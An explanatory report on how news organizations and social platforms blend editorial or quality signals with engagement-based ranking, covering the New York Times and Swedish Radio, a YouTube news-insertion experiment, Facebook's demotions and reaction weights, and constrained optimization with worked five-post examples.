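The New York Times publishes more than 250 stories a day, and its home page has room for 50 to 60. Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), by Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the Times, describes how editors and algorithms share the page. Algorithms help fill nearly half of the page, one block (or "module") at a time.

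For each module, editors pick a pool of stories or write rules that generate one. A contextual bandit then ranks the pool. This algorithm learns by trial which stories readers engage with and adjusts for things like their reading history and location. The Times can combine the bandit's output with a measure of editorial importance, based on either ranks that editors assign or how long a story has held a prominent position on the home page. Finally, filters push down stories that the reader has already read or has seen several times.

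Editors can guarantee a story exposure by pinning it to the top for all readers until they unpin it. Exposure boosting is less strict. The story starts at the top and moves down at a rate the editors set, until the bandit algorithm takes over its placement. An exposure minimum guarantees every story in a module a certain number of impressions before the algorithm decides where it goes. The Times developed these minimums because editors feared that less popular stories would disappear if an algorithm alone ranked them.

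In spring 2024, the newspaper permanently adopted this system for its features module, one of the most widely read parts of the page. Editors then had to make a third fewer daily updates, and overall engagement rose. That gain is relative to a module that editors had arranged by hand, so it reflects what the algorithm added but doesn't measure how much engagement was lost to the guarantees. Yang writes only that higher minimums typically reduce overall engagement and that the Times sets them through experiments and discussion with editors. The Times has published no figures for the gain or the loss. An impression means only that the story appeared on a reader's screen, so the minimum guarantees only a chance of attention.

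Sweden's public radio broadcaster, Sveriges Radio, went further and used editors' judgments to set the order. As its head of digital news development, Olle Zachrison, explains in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (2020), editors rate each story on its importance, on public service values such as reporting from the scene, and on how long it will stay relevant. The ratings produce a score, perhaps 25 points for a significant story. The score starts to fall at publication so that newer stories can overtake it. In September 2020, local newsrooms began using the score to order their websites and playlists automatically. But editors rated most stories "standard", so the algorithm had little besides freshness to rank them by.

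*What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (The Fix, 2024) reports that an analysis of 32,600 clips found 30–40% higher listenership for stories rated highly on both news value and public service values. Some of that difference is probably due to position, since high ratings put a story near the top of the playlist. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), based on fieldwork at Swedish Radio between 2018 and 2023, concludes that the system changed the organization mainly through its rating categories, which led reporters to leave their desks more often, rather than through its sorting.

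### Whether the recommender picks up inserted items

Reserved places would have a larger effect if the engagement-ranked part of the feed also began to show similar items. The best evidence on this comes from Yu and colleagues, although they reserved no places. They played news videos in the background of each user's account to change the data YouTube's recommender had on that user. The recommender still selected what to recommend.

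The study began with 8,600 automated accounts that replayed the viewing histories of 215 real people. Adding news videos equal to 10% of an account's history raised the share of news in YouTube's recommendations to 1.86 times the earlier level, and adding 50% raised it to 3.64 times. Randomly chosen videos from the news channels worked better than the channels' most popular ones.

The human experiment ran from November 2022 to January 2023. Yu and colleagues recruited 2,142 American adults who used YouTube more than once a week and had them install a browser extension for four weeks. In the first week, the extension only recorded what YouTube recommended and what people watched. In weeks 2 and 3, it played a news video in the background every ten minutes for one group, while a second group saw banners about the benefits of news and a control group saw no change. In the fourth week, the extension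 went back to recording only. The analysis covers the 1,188 people who watched enough videos, 430 of them in the background-video group. For that group, news made up the following shares:

| | Week 1, before | Weeks 2–3, during | Week 4, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of recommended videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Of watched videos | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

In the control group, news stayed at 7.7% of recommendations and 3.6% of viewing during weeks 2 and 3. After adjustment for age, party and other differences, the background videos led people to watch 1.01 more news videos per active day than the control group did. In week 4, the difference was 0.25.

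Yu and colleagues do not state in their main text whether they excluded videos that the extension played, so it is unclear how much of the viewing in weeks 2 and 3 people chose themselves. In those weeks, news made up a larger share of viewing than of recommendations, the reverse of the first week, which suggests that the extension's plays may have been counted. But counting them would probably have added far more than one video a day, since the extension played one every ten minutes. Week 4 avoids the problem because the extension had stopped playing videos, and people were still watching about twice as much news as at the start. For most participants, that week fell around Christmas or New Year, when there is less news and perhaps less appetite for it, so the effect might have faded less at another time of year.

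The recommender's response was fairly specific, in that people in the background-video group did not see or watch more political videos from non-news channels. The political slant of their recommendations moved toward the center (from +0.35 to +0.24 among very conservative users, for example), but the videos these users chose remained much further right than the ones YouTube recommended. YouTube use did not fall, and the group was active on 0.57 more days than the control group during the two weeks.

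Asking people to watch more news did much less than changing what the recommender offered. The banners had no detectable effect, and only 12.7% of the people who saw them clicked the button that led to news. Askari and colleagues found something similar on Twitter in early 2023, when their automated accounts encouraged active users to follow news organizations. Among the 28,457 users in the experiment, the effects were small and mostly limited to people who already tweeted about politics.

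One week of follow-up is too short to show how long a recommender keeps the effect of inserted items. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) studied a related question in early 2023: how long YouTube's recommendations reflect a user's earlier viewing. Their automated accounts copied the histories of people who watched a lot of far-right video, then switched to the viewing of someone with moderate tastes. After about 30 moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those of a user who had never watched far-right content. The result was the same whether the account had first watched 30 or 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history.

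The home page changed more slowly. Its average recommendation was close to neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90. Following the far-right viewer for 120 videos instead of 30 made the change even slower.

Thirty videos may be more than Yu and colleagues' participants watched in their final week. The study recorded 113,079 videos watched by the 1,188 people analyzed, about 95 each, or 24 a week. The high share of news recommendations in week 4 could mean that most people hadn't yet watched enough other videos to displace the inserted ones. Unlike the automated accounts, which switched abruptly, they also kept watching some news, which prompted YouTube to keep recommending it. But this feedback was weak, since a one-point rise in the share of news watched raised the next day's share of news recommendations by only an estimated 0.02 points.

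The two experiments don't match exactly. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce viewing of what it calls borderline content, so traces of a far-right history might fade faster than traces of ordinary news. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Real accounts carry more information than a list of videos, and *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) points out that visits to news websites that use Google services may also influence recommendations.

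Li and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the YouTube study, used its results to check their 2026 simulation. They divided the increase in news as a share of what people consumed by the increase in news as a share of what they were shown. The ratio was 1.36 on YouTube, 1.33 for two inserted posts in the simulation and 1.11 for four. The ratios are close, but consumption meant watching videos on YouTube and liking, sharing and commenting on posts in the simulation. The ratios also cover only posts inserted at random places. The simulation drew each feed afresh and had no recommender that learned from the responses, so it cannot show whether one would start recommending the inserted posts itself.

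The YouTube result is probably a best case for a feed with places reserved for curated items, because every background video entered the account's history as played, whether or not the user would have chosen it. In a real feed, people can scroll past inserted items, as they could in the arm of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge field experiments that inserted news posts. If they mostly do, and the platform trains on their responses, the recommender will learn from the skips as well.

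## Blending a quality term into the ranking score

Score blending combines each candidate's quality score with its predicted engagement score, and the feed sorts all candidates by the result. Quality therefore has some influence over every position, whereas a reserved place changes one position and leaves the others to the engagement ranking. The operator has to decide how to combine the two scores.

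### Adding and multiplying

The additive form is

score = E + λQ

The blended ranking score is E + λQ, where E is the score from predicted engagement, Q is the quality score, and λ is the quality weight. At λ = 0, the feed ranks by engagement alone. Each extra unit of Q raises the blended score as much as λ extra units of E, so a popular post and an obscure one get the same bonus for the same quality.

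The multiplicative form is

score = E × f

The factor f depends on quality. It is 1 for posts the operator wants to leave alone, less than 1 for a demotion and more than 1 for a boost. The change in a post's score is proportional to its engagement score, so a factor of 0.5 lowers a score of 1.0 by 0.5 but a score of 0.1 by only 0.05. X uses this form by multiplying the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75.

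Adding a quality bonus and multiplying by a quality factor differ most at extreme scores. A bonus can lift a post that almost nobody is likely to click on, while a factor can't, because a near-zero score stays near zero after any reasonable boost. Multiplication also goes wrong if the engagement formula subtracts points for predicted complaints and the total falls below zero. Halving a score of −4 to demote a post gives −2, which moves the post up instead.

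In the five-post example, λ = 0.2 doesn't change the ranking. P2 scores 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92, still ahead of P3 at 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. At λ = 0.3, P3 moves ahead, with 0.95 to P2's 0.93. P4 enters the feed only when λ exceeds 0.375, where its score equals P2's.

| Quality weight λ | Posts shown | Total E | Total Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | P1, P2, P3 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | P1, P3, P2 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
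| 0.375 to 0.833 | P1, P3, P4 (the order varies) | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Above 0.833 | P3, P4, P5 (the order varies) | 1.9 | 2.2 |

The swap at λ = 0.3 doesn't change the totals, but it does change the attention-weighted values, because the second place gets more attention than the third. With the attention weights from the reserved-place example, the swap raises weighted quality from 0.375 to 0.475 and lowers weighted engagement from 1.650 to 1.625. Reserving the third place for P4 produced the same weighted quality but slightly lower weighted engagement, at 1.600.

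No value of λ produces the feed that the reserved place produced (P1, P2, P4). P3 overtakes P2 at λ = 0.25, and P4 doesn't overtake P3 until λ = 0.5, so P2 and P4 are never both ahead of P3. A weighted sum tends to favor posts that do fairly well on both measures, and it can skip some combinations that an operator might want.

Small demotions can be as ineffective as small weights. Suppose the operator demotes posts with quality below 0.3, which are P1 and P2. Cutting their scores by a tenth gives 0.90 and 0.81, so both still rank above P3, which scores 0.80. P4 replaces P2 only if the cut is larger than a third.

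### Nominal and effective weights

In the example, quality had a sixth of the total weight (0.2, beside 1 for engagement) but no effect on the order. The nominal weight is the number in the formula. The effective weight is how much that number changes the order, which depends on how widely quality varies among the candidates compared with engagement. If all five posts had a quality of 0.9, no λ would reorder them. If the platform scored quality from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, quality would overwhelm engagement at λ = 0.2.

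Twitter's engineers faced the same problem with different kinds of engagement. They originally set the weights so that each kind contributed a nearly equal amount to the average score, according to company documentation quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*. Rare actions therefore needed large weights. In the page's example, a 1% chance of a reply that the author then engages with adds 0.75 to the score, while a 20% chance of a like adds 0.10. Equal average contributions don't guarantee equal influence on the ranking, because a term that adds 0.75 to every post makes up much of the score without changing the order.

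One remedy is to standardize both scores by subtracting each score's average and dividing by its standard deviation. With λ = 0.3, one standard deviation of quality then offsets 0.3 standard deviations of engagement, whatever the original units.

Another approach is to combine ranks instead of raw scores. *Bonsai* (2025), a system for building personalized social media feeds, combines relevance, engagement and recency through a weighted Borda count, which ranks the posts on each criterion and gives them points by position. With five posts, the first might get 4 points and the last 0. The system then multiplies the points by each criterion's weight and adds them up. In the example, with a weight of 1 on engagement, the order doesn't change until the weight on quality reaches 0.5, after which both P3 and P4 pass P2. This method makes the units of the scores irrelevant, but it also ignores the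 size of a lead, so a post that is barely ahead gets as many extra points as one that is far ahead.

Engagement can also influence the ranking without appearing in the formula. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ranked feeds by users' values with no engagement term, but they drew the candidate posts from X's engagement-ranked feed to control for users' interest in the content.

A real feed has many more candidates than the example. Facebook (2021) put the number at more than 1,000 posts per user per day, on average. With so many posts, some will have nearly equal engagement scores, so even a very small λ will usually reorder a few of them. The sharp thresholds in the table come from having only five posts. For a large feed, it is more useful to measure how much a given λ changes the ranking on average.

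### How much engagement a given weight costs

Suppose that E and Q each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is ρ. A negative ρ means that engaging posts tend to have lower quality. If the two scores are jointly normal, the blended score v = E + λQ also follows a bell curve, with variance

Var(v) = 1 + 2ρλ + λ²

Its covariances with engagement and quality are

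Cov(E, v) = 1 + ρλ

Cov(Q, v) = ρ + λ

The feed puts the candidate with the highest v at the top. On average, that candidate's score is k standard deviations above the mean, where k depends only on the number of candidates (about 3.2 for 1,000). For jointly normal variables, the expected quality of a post with score v is v × Cov(Q, v) / Var(v), and the same rule holds for engagement. Putting k√Var(v) in place of v gives

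expected quality = k(ρ + λ) / √(1 + 2ρλ + λ²)

expected engagement = k(1 + ρλ) / √(1 + 2ρλ + λ²)

*Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (Cunningham, 2023) derives the same relationship for a feed that shows every item above a threshold, and allows the two scores to have different spreads.

The following figures are for ρ = −0.3, in units of k.

| λ | Engagement | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −0.30 |
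| 0.1 | 0.995 | −0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | −0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.872 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.592 | 0.59 |

With 1,000 candidates, ranking by engagement alone picks a top post whose quality is about one standard deviation below average. Giving quality a weight of λ = 0.1 removes almost a third of that deficit and reduces the engagement gain, the amount by which the top post beats a randomly chosen candidate on engagement, by about 0.5%. A weight of 0.3 removes the whole deficit and reduces the gain by about 4.6%. This only raises the top post's quality to zero, the average for the candidates, so if most of them are poor, the top post will probably still be poor.

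For small λ, the two formulas are approximately

engagement ≈ k[1 − ½(1 − ρ²)λ²]

quality ≈ k[ρ + (1 − ρ²)λ]

Doubling a small weight λ roughly doubles the improvement in quality but quadruples the loss in engagement. The first posts to change places are nearly tied on engagement, so swapping them reduces engagement very little. As λ grows, the feed starts to swap posts that are further apart in engagement.

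Plotting engagement against quality for every λ traces part of an ellipse. Cunningham uses its shape to distinguish tight trade-offs, in which the weights hardly matter, from loose ones, in which they matter a lot. If ρ were 0.9, ranking by quality alone would keep 90% of the engagement gain, so the choice of λ would make little difference. At ρ = −0.3, ranking by quality alone would pick posts with less engagement than random selection would. In simulations with some other distributions, Cunningham found curves that were egg-shaped but not too far from ellipses.

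Cunningham also expects trade-offs to be less strict for decisions made higher up in a company, because executives can move engineers between products, while a ranking formula can only reorder the available posts. By this reasoning, even a well-chosen λ may improve quality less than changing what teams work on.

### The argument that small mixtures are nearly free

These formulas suggest that a platform could add a little quality to its feed and hardly notice the loss of engagement. The argument rests on four premises:

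1. The feed already ranks for the most engagement it can get.
2. The quality signal is accurate.
3. Users and authors don't change their behavior in response.
4. The scores are on one scale and have thin tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare.

Most production feeds aren't at the engagement optimum, because they already contain quality terms. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms put substantial weight on quality, which implies that they give up some engagement, at least in the short run. This matters because the first step away from the optimum reduces engagement only slightly, while later steps reduce it more. In the model with ρ = −0.3, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the engagement gain by 0.5 points, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the gain by 3.6 points.

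Engagement may also be the wrong measure of a quality term's downside, since companies mostly want retention. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms, and the largest effects came from switching off the terms against clickbait and "ad farms". After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions. After two years, they were less active. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. In both cases, the quality terms seem to have reduced activity slightly at first and increased it later.

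That probably won't hold for every kind of quality. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham separates low-quality material, such as spam and misleading headlines, from sensitive material, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan speech. Both are often engaging, but low-quality material tends to drive users away over time, while sensitive material typically keeps them coming back. Demoting clickbait may therefore raise retention, while demoting hate speech may lower it. The flat top of the engagement curve is a poor guide to either effect, because a ranking that maximizes engagement need not maximize retention.

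The less accurate the quality signal, the more engagement a platform loses for each improvement in quality. Suppose that engagement and quality are unrelated (ρ = 0) and that the platform wants to raise the true quality of its top post by 0.1k. With a perfect signal, it loses about 0.5% of the engagement gain. With a signal that has a correlation of 0.2 with true quality, like the typical survey predictions that one platform described at the workshop, only a fifth of the measured improvement is real. The platform then has to raise measured quality by about 0.5k, and it loses about 13% of the engagement gain. The loss grows roughly with the square of the measured improvement, so a platform that needs five times the measured improvement loses roughly 25 times as much engagement.

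Errors also affect particular people, and an average quality score can rise while those errors continue. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists a 2021 internal warning that certain demotions were less accurate than they should have been, partly because the system relied on web addresses. It lists another about restrictions and demotions that disproportionately affected posts discussing Palestine.

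A calculation that holds posts and users fixed can't account for how people respond to ranking. Viewers may have responded in a way that helped YouTube's watch time recover. Authors can respond less helpfully, as BuzzFeed's chief executive warned Facebook after its 2018 change to promote "meaningful social interactions", according to Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in the Wall Street Journal.

### Facebook's unbounded scores

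Facebook's scores didn't come close to fitting the bell-curve model, in which the best post doesn't score vastly higher than the rest. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, which summarizes the Washington Post's analysis of leaked internal documents, the average post scored a few hundred points, but some scored a billion or more, and the formula had no upper limit.

Facebook's demotions were multiplicative, cutting the score of a post that the company considered harmful by between 50% and 90%. This was a severe penalty for an ordinary post, since a drop from 400 points to 200 could push it below many others. But a post with a billion points would still have 100 million after the largest cut, enough to stay at the top. It would take 22 halvings to bring it down to about 240 points. An additive penalty of a few hundred points would have done even less. Nieman Lab (2021) quotes one employee's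 reaction from the Post's report: "Scary thought: civic demotions not working".

Large boosts elsewhere in the formula can produce such scores. Facebook multiplied the scores of live videos by up to 600. A live video with that boost and a 90% demotion would still score 60 times as high as an otherwise identical recorded video with neither. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook capped the multiplier at 60, which would reduce that advantage to 6 times. The published accounts don't explain how any particular post reached a score of a billion, so this multiplier may have been only part of the reason.

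Demotion probably failed worst where it mattered most, because a fixed percentage cut had the least effect on posts with enormous scores, which Facebook would show to many people. Someone had to check where the posts ended up in people's feeds to discover this, since neither the size of the cut nor the number of posts demoted would have revealed it.

An operator can avoid the problem by capping the engagement score, compressing it with a logarithm before adding the quality term, or combining ranks as *Bonsai* does. It can also bar a demoted post from the top places, though this is no longer blending. A logarithm alone doesn't help a multiplicative demotion, because taking the logarithm after multiplying leaves the order of posts unchanged.

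A demotion can also fail for reasons unrelated to scale. Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* describes an internal memo about a bug that affected as much as half of all News Feed views between October 2021 and March 2022. Views of debunked misinformation rose by up to 30%, and Facebook's systems also failed to demote nudity and violence properly. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, notes that the bug lasted six months before employees fixed it. During that time, anyone reading Facebook's policies would have thought the company was demoting these posts.

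### The angry reaction

Facebook's treatment of the angry emoji is the best-known case of a platform changing a weight and getting better content with little apparent downside. From 2017, Facebook's ranking counted an emoji reaction as five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that a Washington Post article on these weights, especially its headline and graphic, implied that Facebook had singled out anger, when "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" all started with the same weight. Anger was also the least used reaction.

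Even with equal weights, angry reactions more often boosted low-quality posts, as Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019. Facebook reduced the weights in stages, and by the end of 2020 an angry reaction had a weight of zero. Nieman Lab reports that users then saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

Cutting the weight from five to zero was arithmetically a form of score blending, because it is the same as keeping the old score and subtracting 5 × the predicted chance of an angry reaction. That prediction estimates engagement, so it isn't a values-based signal, but subtracting it had some of the same effect. The change also probably reduced engagement only slightly, for a reason that fits the model above. A rarely used reaction contributes little to most posts' scores, so removing it reorders few posts, and the posts it does reorder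 are disproportionately bad ones.

The result is encouraging, but a test that found "no change in activity" could have missed a small loss. The accounts of the documents don't give the test's length or the smallest change it could have detected, and the short-term losses at YouTube and in Facebook's holdout were only around half a percent. The feed also kept other terms that could reward arguments. As of January 2018, Facebook gave a text comment 15 to 30 points, three to six times the most it ever gave an angry reaction.

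Facebook made related changes for political posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, ranking them partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey, a values-based signal, reduced views of misinformation by 12%. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe also use modified rules to rank political and health content. An operator can therefore change the ranking of a narrow category where engagement and quality conflict and leave the rest of the feed unchanged.

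### Choosing weights by value, noise and strategy

The angry reaction was poorly weighted for years, partly because companies have little theory for choosing weights. Milli and colleagues provide some in *Choosing the Right Weights*. Their model has one user, two producers, and a feed that ranks one producer's item above the other's. One item is more valuable to the user, meaning the user would prefer it on reflection. This value can't be observed, so the feed ranks the items by a weighted sum of several predicted behaviors, such as clicks and likes.

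Each behavior has a "value-faithfulness", which is how much more likely the user is to do it on the better item than on the worse one. Each prediction also has a variance, which reflects the error that comes from limited training data. Without any manipulation by producers, the weights that give the better item the highest chance of coming first are

weight on a behavior ∝ value-faithfulness / variance

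Weighting each behavior by its value-faithfulness divided by its variance can favor a behavior that seems less meaningful. Suppose a like has a value-faithfulness of 0.2 and a variance of 0.04, while a click has 0.1 and 0.01. The ratios are 5 and 10, so the click should get twice the weight of the like, even though it is half as faithful. These weights rank the better item first 84% of the time, compared with 80% when weighting by faithfulness alone and 76% when using only likes.

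The same reasoning could apply to a quality signal if its errors were independent of the errors in the engagement predictions. A survey might warrant a large λ because users report directly what they value, but a model trained on few answers would have high variance and warrant a smaller one. Collecting more answers would then justify raising λ, even if the operator's view of quality had not changed.

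Milli and colleagues tested their formula on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They defined value by the "love" reaction and estimated the faithfulness of every other reaction from its correlation with "love". They then used the weights from one month of 2017 to rank the next month's links, considering only links with at least 100,000 views. The comparison included Facebook's own relative weights at the time and weights based on faithfulness alone.

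The formula put the most weight on "love" and "wow". It produced more total user value than either alternative, and its top links contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality sites. The improvement over Facebook's weights is partly due to the test's design, because the test defined "love" as value and Facebook counted "angry" as much as "love". The improvement over the weights based on faithfulness alone is more informative, since those weights use the same definition of value and differ only in ignoring noise. The lower misinformation is also informative, because the formula didn't use fact-checkers' ratings. But the test reordered links that had already spread on Facebook, used the same ranking for everybody and involved no live users.

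In the model, producers can also manipulate behavior, for example by writing a clickbait headline, and the effort this takes depends on the behavior. In equilibrium, both producers put in the same effort, so the better item is as likely to come first as before and the best weights for the user don't change. The producers are worse off, because each has to spend effort just to keep up. The best weights for producers therefore favor behaviors that are hard to manipulate as well as faithful to value. Noise has a less regular effect on the best weights for producers. Manipulation brings little benefit when predictions are very noisy, because the ranking is close to random, and also when they are very precise, because a little extra effort rarely changes which item comes first.

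The finding that manipulation leaves users unharmed depends on strong assumptions. The model fixes each item's true value, so a misleading headline wastes the producer's effort but doesn't make the item worse to read. In the model, manipulation is also equally easy for both producers. If a tabloid can write clickbait more easily than a careful newspaper can, their efforts won't cancel out, and a heavy weight on clicks will favor the tabloid.

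## Optimizing engagement under a quality constraint

In constrained optimization, the operator sets a minimum quality level, or floor, and an algorithm finds the most engaging feed that meets it. With score blending, the operator instead picks the quality weight λ and then finds out how much quality the feed has.

People in a company may find it easier to agree on a minimum than on a weight. LinkedIn's engineers asked product managers and executives how much a click on one home-page feature was worth compared with a click on another. Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) report in *Constrained Optimization for Homepage Relevance* that specifying how much traffic each feature should get was easier.

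### A floor on quality or a floor on engagement

The problem has two versions. If E and Q are the total engagement and quality of a list of posts, and e and q are the floors, the versions are

maximize E while Q ≥ q

maximize Q while E ≥ e

In the five-post example, a quality floor of 1.2 selects P1, P2 and P4, the same posts as the reserved place did. Their engagement of 2.5 is the highest of any set that meets the floor. In the other version, the operator sets a floor on engagement instead. If the feed must keep 90% of its original engagement, or 2.43 out of 2.7, the best set is again P1, P2 and P4. At 95%, only the original feed qualifies, so quality doesn't rise. At 88%, the feed becomes P1, P3 and P4, and quality reaches 1.6.

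Agarwal and Chen (2016), in *Multiobjective Optimization*, give the example of a website that maximizes revenue while keeping at least 95% of the clicks and 90% of the time spent that it could achieve. They treat the percentages as a business decision.

A quality floor and an engagement floor can select the same list today but protect different people if good posts become less engaging. With a quality floor, quality stays at the floor and engagement falls, which protects those who benefit from quality, such as readers or the people a false post would harm. An engagement floor lets quality fall instead, which protects the company and the advertisers and producers who depend on its traffic.

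The versions also fail differently. If P4 and P5 are missing from the pool, the remaining posts have a total quality of 0.8. No list can then meet a quality floor of 1.2, so the system needs a fallback rule. With an engagement floor of 2.43, the system still produces a feed, with a total quality of 0.8, and gives no warning.

KDnuggets' *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking* (2020) describes a weight that shifts the feed between job or article recommendations, which people mostly click on, and posts that encourage comments. LinkedIn tuned this weight while holding "passive" consumption constant. Comments are a form of engagement, not a values-based signal, but a company could protect engagement in the same way while adding a values-based signal. An informal floor on sessions can have a similar effect.

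### The multiplier as the price of quality

Checking every list is easy with five posts, but 1,000 candidates make about 166 million sets of three. The standard method, which goes back to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces the floor with a price. It defines

L(x, λ) = E(x) + λ(Q(x) − q)

where x is a list, q is the floor and λ, which can't be negative, is the multiplier. A list above the floor gains λ for each extra unit of quality, and a list below it loses λ for each missing unit. Since λq is the same for every list, the list with the highest L is also the one with the highest E + λQ. The multiplier is therefore the quality weight from score blending, and the feed can find the best list by sorting individual posts.

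A second problem, the dual, determines the right λ. Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any list reaches at a given λ. For a list that meets the floor, Q(x) − q is zero or more, so its engagement can't exceed D(λ). Each λ thus gives an upper limit on the engagement possible under the floor, and the dual problem is to find the λ with the lowest limit. With a floor of 1.2, the limits are:

| λ | Best list | Upper limit D(λ) |
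|---|---|---|
| 0 | P1, P2, P3 | 2.70 |
| 0.2 | P1, P2, P3 | 2.62 |
| 0.375 | P1, P2, P3 or P1, P3, P4 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | P1, P3, P4 | 2.60 |
| 1.0 | P3, P4, P5 | 2.90 |

The lowest limit is 2.55, at λ = 0.375. Replacing P2 with P4 in the original feed lowers engagement by 0.3 and raises quality by 0.8, a loss of 0.375 in engagement per unit of quality. The multiplier λ equals this rate, so raising the quality floor by 0.1 lowers the limit by 0.0375.

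The engagement lost per unit of added quality depends on the height of the quality floor. Below 0.8 it is zero, because the engagement-ranked feed already meets the floor. Between 0.8 and 1.6 it is 0.375, and above 1.6 it is 0.833, the loss per unit from replacing P1 with P5. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025), which explains the same method for advertising, calls a constraint "active" or "inactive" depending on whether it changes the solution. A floor below 0.8 is inactive, so a company can truthfully announce one without changing its feed.

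For a floor e on engagement, the corresponding expression is Q + μ(E − e), where μ is the quality given up per additional unit of engagement. Ranking by Q + μE gives the same order as ranking by E + λQ with λ = 1/μ, so both versions of the problem use the same family of blended lists.

### When a weight and a floor are equivalent

If a list has the highest blended score under a positive weight on quality, it also maximizes engagement among lists that meet a quality floor equal to its own quality. Any list that met that floor and had more engagement would have had a higher blended score.

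The reverse can fail. A floor of 1.2 selects the set P1, P2, P4, which no λ produces. That set comes closest at λ = 0.375, where its blended score is 2.95 and the lists on either side of it both score 3.00.

The constrained list also keeps P2, the lowest-quality post of the five. A minimum for total quality allows one very good post to make up for a very bad one. An operator who mainly wants to remove the worst posts needs a minimum quality for each post.

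If the floor applies to average quality over many requests, the operator can raise average engagement from the single list's 2.5 to 2.55 by choosing at random, with equal probability, between the lists (P1, P2, P3) and (P1, P3, P4). Average quality is then 1.2. No other method can achieve higher average engagement, because 2.55 equals the upper limit from the dual problem.

If every list is plotted by its quality and engagement, weights can select only the lists on the upper edge of the smallest convex shape (one with no dents) that contains all the points. The list P1, P2, P4 lies 0.05 below the line between its two neighbors, so no weight selects it. A floor on a single list has an equivalent weight exactly when the best list that meets the floor lies on that edge. If the operator can average over lists, every point on the edge becomes available, and every attainable floor has an equivalent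 weight.

Published results also rely on convexity. *Web Appendix for Multi-Objective Personalization of Marketing Interventions* (Rafieian, Kapoor and Sharma, 2024) cites the result that weighted sums recover every efficient trade-off if the set of achievable outcomes is convex. *Optimising Trade-offs Among Stakeholders in Ad Auctions* (2014) proves that the constrained problem and its dual have the same value if the feasible choices form a convex set, the objective and constraints are linear, and a further technical condition holds.

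At λ = 0.375 the two lists tie, so besides setting the weight, the operator has to decide how often to show each list. This matters less on a large site, where people's feeds change at different values of λ and few are tied at any one value. *Online Ranking with Constraints* (Shah, Soni and Chevalier, 2017) shows that using one weight per constraint and then ranking as usual comes close to the best possible result over many sessions.

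### Finding the price as traffic arrives

One way to find λ is to search for it on past data. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024), based on a large field experiment, describes an algorithm that first checks whether the ranking meets its relevance floor without a multiplier. If not, the algorithm tries a multiplier of 1 and doubles it until the listings reach the floor, which leaves a range to search. In the five-post example, λ = 1 overshoots the floor of 1.2. Repeatedly halving the range then gives 0.5 (too high), 0.25 (too low) and 0.375, where the two lists tie.

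Shah and colleagues record the first sessions as a sample, solve a linear program for that sample, and use the resulting "shadow prices" as weights in every later ranking. If the sample is 1% of all sessions, they scale the floor to the sample's size and raise it by 4%, so that chance differences between the sample and later traffic are unlikely to cause a shortfall.

A system can also adjust the price after each request:

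new λ = λ + η(q − Q shown), or zero if that is negative

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. Suppose η is 0.1, the floor is 1.2 and λ starts at zero. The feed first shows P1, P2, P3, which falls 0.4 short, so λ rises to 0.04. After ten such requests λ reaches 0.40, and the feed switches to P1, P3, P4. That list exceeds the floor by 0.4, so λ drops to 0.36 and the feed switches back. From then on the updates alone keep the feed alternating between the two lists, which produces the equal mixture, with an average quality of 1.2 and an average engagement of 2.55.

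The feed never makes up the quality missing from those first ten requests, although the loss becomes negligible over a long period. A larger step would shorten the delay but make the weight on quality fluctuate more.

This arithmetic treats each list's predicted quality as its true quality. Shah and colleagues assume that their predictions are perfect, reasoning that errors tend to cancel out over many sessions if the models are consistent. That assumption is riskier for a quality score, because choosing the posts with the highest predicted quality favors posts that the model overrates.

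### From Yahoo's front page to LinkedIn's home page

Yahoo developed much of this approach for the articles on its front page. Deepak Agarwal, who worked on it there and later at LinkedIn, described the problem in a 2011 lecture, *Recommender Systems*. In his example, one article has a click rate of 5% and a value of 5 per click, while another has a click rate of 4.9% and a value of 10 per click. Over 1,000 visits, the first gets 50 clicks worth 250 in total and the second gets 49 clicks worth 490, so showing the second article nearly doubles the value and loses only one click.

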